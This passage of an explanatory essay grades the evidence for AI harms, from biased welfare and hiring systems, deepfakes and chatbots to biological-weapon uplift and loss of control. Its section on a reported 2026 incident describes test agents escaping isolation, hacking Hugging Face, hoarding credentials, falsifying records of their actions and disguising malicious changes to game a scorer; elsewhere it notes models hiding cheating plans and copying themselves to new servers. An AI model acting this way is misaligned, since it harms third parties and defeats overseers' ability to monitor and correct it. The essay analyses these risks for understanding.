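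The harm and the model's use of nationality are beyond dispute. It is much less clear how many of the families the model brought to officials' attention, especially since the affair began years before the model was introduced. Not every victim can therefore be counted as a victim of AI. But the officials were not solely to blame, since the model affected whom they examined and gave them no reasons they could question.

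Removing nationality from the inputs does not solve the problem. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described Amsterdam's years-long attempt to build a fair model for detecting errors in welfare applications. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. Its developers reweighted the data to correct this, but in a trial on real applications the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Unlike the tax authority, the city measured the errors for each group before the system could harm many people.

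### Hiring

Recent audits show that language models can treat otherwise identical applicants differently according to their names. They disagree about whom the models favour.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank documents by how closely they match a text. They matched more than 500 CVs against more than 500 job descriptions, varying the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with White people to a statistically significant degree in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%. The percentages are shares of tests and do not measure how many jobs each group would get.

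Language models that evaluate job applicants tend to favour women. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for jobs in 70 occupations. The models chose the woman in 57% of cases. They chose the candidate listed first in the prompt in 63% of cases, so order affected their choices more than sex did.

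In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women slightly higher, and Black men slightly lower, than White men with similar qualifications. If an employer interviewed everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change an applicant's chances of an interview by about one to three percentage points.

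Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little hiring bias in language models given simple prompts. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a statement that it hired selectively, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants.

These results do not necessarily contradict one another, because the audits used different models and gave them different tasks. The design of an audit also affects how large a bias looks. If a model rates two candidates 80.1 and 80.0 out of 100, it may choose the first every time when it has to pick one, but an employer who interviews everyone above 75 would interview both. The direction of a bias in one product is therefore poor evidence of its direction in another, and employers would need to test the system they use.

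Language models should be compared with real employers, who also discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and reported in 2022 that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. An and colleagues found gaps of similar size in language models. A language model could therefore be no worse than a typical employer for a Black man and better for a woman, although a single popular model could repeat the same preference at thousands of companies.

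People do not reliably correct biased hiring software. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. The experiment is evidence that biased recommendations can lead to biased decisions, but it did not involve real hiring.

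The most important attempt to prove such harm is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued in 2023. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), he says that companies using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. A quick rejection suggests that a machine made the decision, but not that race, age or disability affected it, because an automatic check for a required licence would be just as fast.

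The plaintiffs rely mainly on *disparate impact*, a legal theory that requires them to show that the tools produced significantly worse results for a protected group, but not that anyone intended this. They argue that the tools learned from past hiring data and applied a common screening logic across employers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. They also complain of indirect signals, such as gaps in employment history, which people with disabilities or illnesses may be more likely to have, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

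Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools consider only qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that employers make their own decisions. It also says each customer sets up the software differently, and that most have never used the function that compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement, one of the three functions in dispute. If so, evidence from one employer may be of little use in judging what happened at another.

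The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but allowed the case to continue. In May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join a collective claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to dissolve that group and to reject a wider class action that could include millions of people. She plans to hear arguments about the wider class in March 2027.

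Applicants could join the group without proving that the software harmed them, so the size of the group is not evidence of harm. The small number of lawsuits over such tools is also only weak evidence that they are fair, since experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective concernant la présélection par IA* suggest that many applicants do not know that employers use AI to screen them. For now, the objection is strongest in hiring, where researchers have shown disparities in tests but have much less evidence about real jobs.

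### Sexual deepfakes and chatbots

The cause of harm is clear with sexual *deepfakes*, realistic fake images or videos of real people, because someone uses an AI system to make the image, and the image is either harmful in itself or leads to harm. Forging such images used to take skill and time, but now it may take only a photograph and an app. Women are the main targets. In 2019 the company Deeptrace examined the pornographic deepfake videos it could find online, and every one depicted women.

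Victims of sexual deepfakes are harder to count because systematic data are lacking, as Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026. Surveys give some indication. Thorn, an American child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that 6% said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the previous year. Both figures depend on what respondents report, but some will not know that a fake exists, and others may be unsure whether AI was used.

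The harm can also grow very quickly. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate counts images rather than victims, and some of the images may have been legal or consensual. But even if the number of victims was only a small fraction of the total, many people would have been harmed.

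It is much harder to establish that a chatbot caused harm to a child or a person in crisis. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The company settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether its chatbot had caused his death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their son's suicide at 16 in 2025, and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Transcripts in such cases can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to a vulnerable child, but they cannot easily show whether the child would otherwise have lived, especially if he was already suicidal.

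Companies have the best data on how common dangerous conversations are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

This number shows how many people a bad answer could reach, not how much harm ChatGPT has done. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who are considering it. The number is also a company's estimate about its own product, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the conversations.

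Experiments that could establish the cause have so far studied adults and milder outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Chatbots can also help, as Heinz and colleagues (2025) found when they tested a therapy chatbot with 210 adults who had mental health problems. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among those who used it, much more than in the control group. Clinicians supervised the trial, and its results do not show that an ordinary chatbot is safe for a child in crisis.

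### Young workers

Young Americans have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If 100 people worked in each category at the start, 89 would remain in the first and 110 in the second. Since

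89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. This is a gap in growth. It does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, and most of the change came from firms hiring fewer beginners. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

Several findings suggest that AI is a cause. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, but not where they mainly use it to assist their own work. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. It also kept widening after rates peaked.

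Education weakens the result considerably. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have suffered from something else, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. Comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the following differences in young people's employment growth:

| What the comparison allows for | Difference |
|---|---|
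| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

They point out that AI might have its effect through education, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure. The comparison cannot show which interpretation is right.

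The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole, partly because it includes more large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In a national survey it was only 2 points, which is compatible with no gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

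Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as the main explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer experienced applicants. The jobs that people can do at home are largely those that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by remote work and by exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical, so a study that looks at only one of these factors can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

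An analysis of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia found that high exposure to either AI or remote work, considered separately, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When both were considered together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, which also supports this finding.

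The dispute is still open. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline in the junior share of hiring. The two teams measure seniority differently and use different records, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler say explicitly that they have not ruled out strong effects on the labour market, and because their data end in 2025, they cannot exclude a later effect.

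Other evidence suggests that the effect has not been large so far. A paper by Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5%, though the gap between that rate and the rate for all graduates has been widening. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. These findings are compatible with the 19% gap, because someone who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only about 2%.

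NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which entry-level employment grew by 12% over two years at the firms that invested most in AI. But successful, growing firms may hire more people and buy more AI, so this comparison does not show that AI creates junior jobs. Payroll data do show the fall in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible contributor, but nobody has yet shown how much of the fall AI caused.

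### How strong is the evidence in each case?

There is evidence of discrimination by AI in the hospital program, where researchers traced the disparity to a specific design choice. There is also evidence in the Dutch case, where the model explicitly used nationality, although its share of the damage is uncertain. For face recognition, the wrongful arrests and the unequal error rates are both well documented, but the link between them is less so. The evidence is weakest for hiring by language models.

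The same cases recur partly because outsiders can seldom see both a system's decisions and what happened to the people affected. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to a hospital's records, and the Dutch affair led to official investigations. A topic may also be missing from a prominent review for reasons other than weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of their 2026 report because they had narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems.

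The table grades the evidence for each case, with deepfakes and chatbots on separate rows because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Case | Did harm occur? | Has anyone measured it? | Was AI the cause? | How widespread is it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care program | Yes, sicker Black patients missed extra help | Yes, at one hospital | Yes, by predicting cost instead of illness | Millions scored, number harmed unknown | Strong |
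| Face recognition | Yes, wrongful arrests | Error rates yes, arrests only in part | Yes, together with police errors | At least eight known US cases by January 2025 | Strong for arrests, moderate for the role of racial bias |
| Dutch benefits | Yes, false accusations and ruinous debts | Victims yes, the model's share no | In part, with officials and the law | Tens of thousands of parents | Strong for harm, moderate for AI's role |
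| Hiring | Alleged, not yet proven in the Workday case | Mostly in tests | Yes in tests, undecided for real rejections | Unknown | Moderate for bias in tests, weak for lost jobs |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Partly, through surveys | Yes, in the hands of users | Probably more than a million children a year, number of women unknown | Strong |
| Chatbots and people in crisis | Deaths after chatbot use, cause disputed | Risky conversations only | Undecided | Unknown | Weak |
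| Young workers | Yes, fewer jobs for beginners in exposed occupations | Yes, with a much smaller gap in national data | Disputed | A 19% gap in a large US payroll sample | Moderate for the gap, weak for AI as its cause |

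## What evidence is there of a danger to humanity as a whole?

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so researchers have no case to examine like the hospital program or the Dutch benefits affair. They can instead divide the feared outcome into steps and look for evidence of each one. The outcome requires every step, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another.

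Most of the debate concerns two routes to catastrophe. In *misuse*, people cause the catastrophe with the help of AI. The system must give them real help, someone must use it to attack, defences must fail, and the harm must spread around the world. In *loss of control*, the danger comes from the AI system itself. It must be capable enough to do great harm, pursue aims its makers did not intend, escape their attempts to correct it, and cause a result nobody can reverse. In a third, slower route, harms like those already happening accumulate, without any attack or escape, until societies can no longer correct course.

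### Does AI help people to make biological weapons?

Biological weapons are a central worry about the misuse of AI, because an infectious disease could spread far beyond the site of an attack. Leading language models outperform experts on some written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. But making a virus also takes manual skill, and written tests do not measure whether a model can teach that skill to a beginner.

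*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

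The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. In the table, P is the probability of a difference in favour of AI at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect.

| | AI and internet | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
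| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The result in the first row is only weakly reassuring, because nine successes among 153 people are too few to rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the lower success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

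They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A novice with a 10% chance of success using the internet alone would have about a 14% chance with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

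AI helped least where the participants could not judge its answers. The models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Participants who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

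The trial could overstate or understate the danger of a real attempt. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anybody to combine them into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But a real attacker could also have scientific training, more time, better software or, most importantly, newer models than those in the trial, which date from mid-2025.

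Developers are more worried about newer models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

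These reports do not contradict the trial. A team with money and expertise can spot wrong answers and use correct ones, which the novices often could not. Also, a developer that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much they would help a novice in a laboratory.

### From help to a global catastrophe

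Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. By contrast, there is no publicly known biological attack that depended on AI. Perhaps very few people want to carry one out, or perhaps those who do cannot get the materials. These explanations have different implications because better AI could help with missing knowledge but would not give anybody a motive.

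There is good evidence that individual defences fail. Users can sometimes get a forbidden answer from a model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Developers cannot recall an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of other models. But an attacker would also have to get past the suppliers of biological materials, the police and the health authorities, and no experiment has tested all these defences together. AI can also strengthen these defences. In computer security, where attackers and defenders already use AI, Bengio and colleagues could not say which would gain more.

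Diseases and malicious programs can spread worldwide without AI. COVID-19 reached almost every country and killed millions of people, and in 2017 the program WannaCry hit computers in about 150 countries within days. A biological or digital attack could therefore have worldwide effects, but humanity recovered from both COVID-19 and WannaCry, and an attack would have to be far worse than either to cripple humanity permanently.

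### Loss of control: the evidence in 2023

The case for loss of control used to rest mainly on argument. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed six researchers who work on the danger, none of them a sceptic. She examined *misaligned power-seeking*, in which an AI system seeks power to achieve goals that conflict with human ones.

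She found strong evidence that systems can end up with the wrong goal through *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal objective without doing what the designer intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly while crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

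One of Hadshar's examples is the hospital program, which did well at predicting costs but not at finding the patients who most needed help. The same mechanism therefore appears both in a documented harm to one group and in the argument about extinction. But the mechanism does not lead to catastrophe by itself. The hospital program could not resist when researchers found the fault and tried other versions.

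There was much less evidence for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Examples like this are harmless, and researchers can interpret them in more than one way.

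Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments and some mathematical proofs for power-seeking itself, but no public example in a real system. Some of the researchers she interviewed said that such examples played only a small part in their concern. The lack of examples could mean that the systems of 2023 did not pursue any goal consistently enough to seek power, or that the argument for expecting power-seeking is wrong. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

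### What tests had shown by the end of 2025

Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence later, when there were more experiments to draw on. Their report describes three separate conditions for loss of control: a system's abilities, its tendency to use them against people's intentions, and the environment in which it runs. The environment matters because an agent that can create accounts and rent computers has far more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that answers customers' questions, even if both use the same model.

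In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers, and the systems became better at convincing people that the answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Some models have also learned to hide their plans to cheat on tests. Training against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it, and could lead to outputs that evade monitoring.

AI systems were further from having the abilities needed for loss of control. Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not deal with unexpected obstacles, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and parameters to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, so they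 could not have kept themselves running outside the laboratory. These failures are the main reason Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked these abilities.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical account, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

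Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

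The agents were trying to pass their test. Some of the tasks had no solution, and these led to much of the activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

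The incident is evidence that AI agents are *capable* of serious damage. The agents involved worked towards a common goal for days, divided the work and broke into a real company, although evidence reviewed a few months earlier had shown agents failing at long tasks. By sharing their discoveries, they did things that a single agent probably could not have done. Their coordination was far from perfect, since they overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to wait. Breaking into one technology company also requires far less capability than overpowering humanity would.

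The incident supports the step about *unintended aims* even more strongly. It was specification gaming, as in the boat race, but this time there was a real victim. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical and joined in anyway, while some refused. Some agents also collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which is closer to power-seeking than anything Hadshar could cite in 2023. But they did this while trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation shows a lasting aim to gain power over people.

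OpenAI's analysis suggests that the behaviour came from training. Complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs for the main model, which rewarded them. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI thinks it grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Developers may therefore be able to reduce such behaviour by changing what they reward, but OpenAI had not intended to reward it.

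The evidence on whether the agents *escaped correction* is mixed. One of OpenAI's teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what these meant. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alarm led to an investigation only on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the agents' records they examined, the agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. These were small trials of a technique for fooling the scoring program, and in the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about the falsification were trying to fool that program, not people. But agents also disguised other actions. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a false, harmless-sounding description.

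Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked away the main model. Its account mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent this. The incident is therefore not evidence for the last step, an *irreversible* result. The agents operated outside anyone's control for several days, but OpenAI still had a clear way to regain control, so the incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

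The test conditions limit what the incident can show about ordinary use. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and had left out safeguards that it uses for its customers. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are reassuring, but OpenAI obtained them after the incident and was assessing its own products. Developers will also keep testing powerful models with fewer safeguards to find out what the models can do.

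The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The investigators spent six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and the agents made mistakes. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

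Other reports suggest that the problem is not limited to one company's test. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. These cases do not show how often agents misbehave.

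### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing kinds of AI could be a risk factor for other catastrophes, meaning that they could raise the probability of a catastrophe without directly causing it. For example, if AI-made falsehoods destroy people's trust in health authorities, a pandemic could kill more people, and if AI increases tension between states, nuclear war becomes more likely. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and maps possible causes and effects, but it does not estimate how strong the connections are.

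The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk would come from an overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk would come from many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic upheaval, which gradually weaken a society until a further shock makes it collapse.

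The difference is easy to see in a simple inequality. Let S be the size of a shock and R the largest shock that a society can survive. The society collapses if

S > R

A decisive catastrophe results from an enormous shock, while an accumulative one happens when a society's resilience has fallen so far that an ordinary shock is enough. For example, a country with trusted officials, working hospitals and money in reserve might survive a long power grid failure that could be fatal to a country that had lost all three.

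Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose power without any shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. A government that raises most of its revenue from a few AI firms could more easily ignore its citizens. It would then be less likely to protect their jobs and incomes, and losing these would reduce their influence further. Each decision to replace people could be reasonable for whoever makes it, but the end result could still be permanent disempowerment.

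There is good evidence for the beginning of this route because it starts from harms that are already happening, including the discrimination and abuse described above. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people accept its answers too readily. There is much less evidence that such harms reinforce one another. To establish that, researchers would have to show, for instance, that AI-made falsehoods reduced trust in a government and that the loss of trust made the government worse at regulating AI.

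Societies have also corrected some of the harms. The Dutch benefits affair led to an inquiry and the fall of a government, Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after a pilot, and Detroit changed its rules on arrests. These cases count against the claim that societies are already losing the ability to correct course, though the Dutch correction took more than a decade. If corrections came later and later, or stopped, that would support the claim. Without such a measure, almost any new harm could seem to confirm it.

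### The sceptics' case

Much of the sceptics' case concerns the *intelligence explosion*, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine that was better than people at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than humans. At the end of 2025 El Louadi compared this idea with the evidence and found nothing that confirmed it. He makes five main arguments:

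- No AI system has ever improved itself continuously. Experiments designed to achieve this produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then stalled, and human researchers made all the major advances of 2023 to 2025.
- AI has improved smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, without the sudden acceleration that an explosion would produce.
- Progress is becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.
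- Known faults such as false statements, bias and flattery are ordinary statistical errors. A system that flatters its users is showing too much deference to people, which is hardly what one would expect from a future tyrant.
- After sixty years without an explosion, people should consider one less likely than before.

The first argument needs an update because AI now contributes much more to its own development than it did in El Louadi's account, although nobody has shown that it can keep improving without people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. AI agents did less well in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct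 open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

A smooth increase can also suddenly make new things possible. Children grow by a few centimetres a year, but one day they can reach the handle of the front door. If AI systems became dangerous at a particular level of ability, steady progress would eventually reach it. The smooth curves are good evidence that no explosion had happened by 2025, but weaker evidence against danger from gradual progress.

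The figures on rising costs are weak evidence that developers are getting less for their money, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that improves from 86% to 90% gains only 4 percentage points but eliminates more than a quarter of its remaining errors (4 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.29). Gains on any such test must shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if the models are improving as fast as before. Returns may well be falling, but a harder test would be needed to show it.

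The argument about ordinary faults is right that false statements and biased answers can be explained without assuming hostility or consciousness. But the attack on Hugging Face did not require hostility either. The agents coordinated, tried to obtain passwords and falsified records because they were trying to pass a test. A system can be sycophantic in one situation and dangerous in another, and trying to succeed may even be what makes it dangerous. El Louadi also writes that catastrophic failures of alignment have become much rarer every year, but he gives no figures for this.

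How much sixty years without an explosion should reduce its probability depends on what exactly one expects. According to Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(no explosion so far, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(no explosion so far, if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that the systems of 2025 were good enough to start an explosion quickly. Seeing no explosion is then much less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so the odds should fall a great deal. But suppose the hypothesis is that an explosion will begin only when machines can match the best human AI researchers. They could not do so in those sixty years, so the probability of seeing no explosion is close to 1 whether the hypothesis is true or false, and the odds hardly change. El Louadi's argument therefore works against people who expected an explosion by now, but not against those who expect it later.

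A researcher who is himself worried about AI describes a stronger objection in one of Hadshar's interviews. He says the best criticism he hears is that the evidence is weaker than what governments normally require for expensive policies, and that anybody who accepted it would also have to accept many other strange claims supported by equally weak arguments. The Hugging Face incident answers part of this objection, because some of the early steps have now been observed, but the objection still applies to the last steps, which nobody has observed.

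Sceptics of loss of control also have reason to take the slower route seriously. El Louadi considers observable dangers more urgent, including the concentration of computing power, 90% of which he says four firms control. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same kind of dependence on AI and its owners. El Louadi could accept the first steps in their account without believing in superintelligence, and they would then disagree about whether societies can still reverse the trend.

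### The evidence for each step

The table grades the evidence for each step separately, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Route | Step | Best evidence | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI gives real help | Use in cyberattacks, and some faster progress by novices in a biology laboratory | A laboratory trial with 2026 models | Strong for cyberattacks, weak to moderate for biology |
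| Misuse | Someone uses it to attack | Operations by criminals and state-linked groups | A known biological attack that depended on AI | Strong for cyberattacks, weak for biology |
| Misuse | Defences fail | Users who get around the safeguards of AI models | A test of several defences together | Strong for single defences, weak for all of them |
| Misuse | The harm spreads globally | Pandemics and malicious software that spread without AI | Any event from which humanity could not recover | Strong for worldwide spread, weak for permanent damage |
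| Loss of control | The system is capable enough | The attack on Hugging Face | Abilities sufficient for a global catastrophe | Strong for serious damage, weak for a catastrophe |
| Loss of control | It pursues unintended aims | Cheating in many tests, in some cases with real victims | A lasting aim to gain power | Strong for unintended aims, weak for lasting power-seeking |
| Loss of control | It escapes correction | Several days of undetected activity and some falsified records | Successful resistance to being stopped | Moderate for brief evasion, weak for lasting escape |
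| Loss of control | Nobody can reverse the result | Conceptual arguments | Any observed case | Weak |
| Slower route | Present harms weaken societies | Documented harms to groups and early signs of overreliance on AI | Measurements of the effect on institutions | Strong for the harms, weak to moderate for their wider effect |
| Slower route | The harms reinforce one another | Conceptual arguments and scenarios | Studies that trace one harm to another | Weak |
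| Slower route | Societies can no longer correct course | Conceptual arguments, with several successful corrections as evidence against | A sustained decline in the ability to correct harms | Weak |

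## Why do the largest risks remain speculative, and can they be given a probability?

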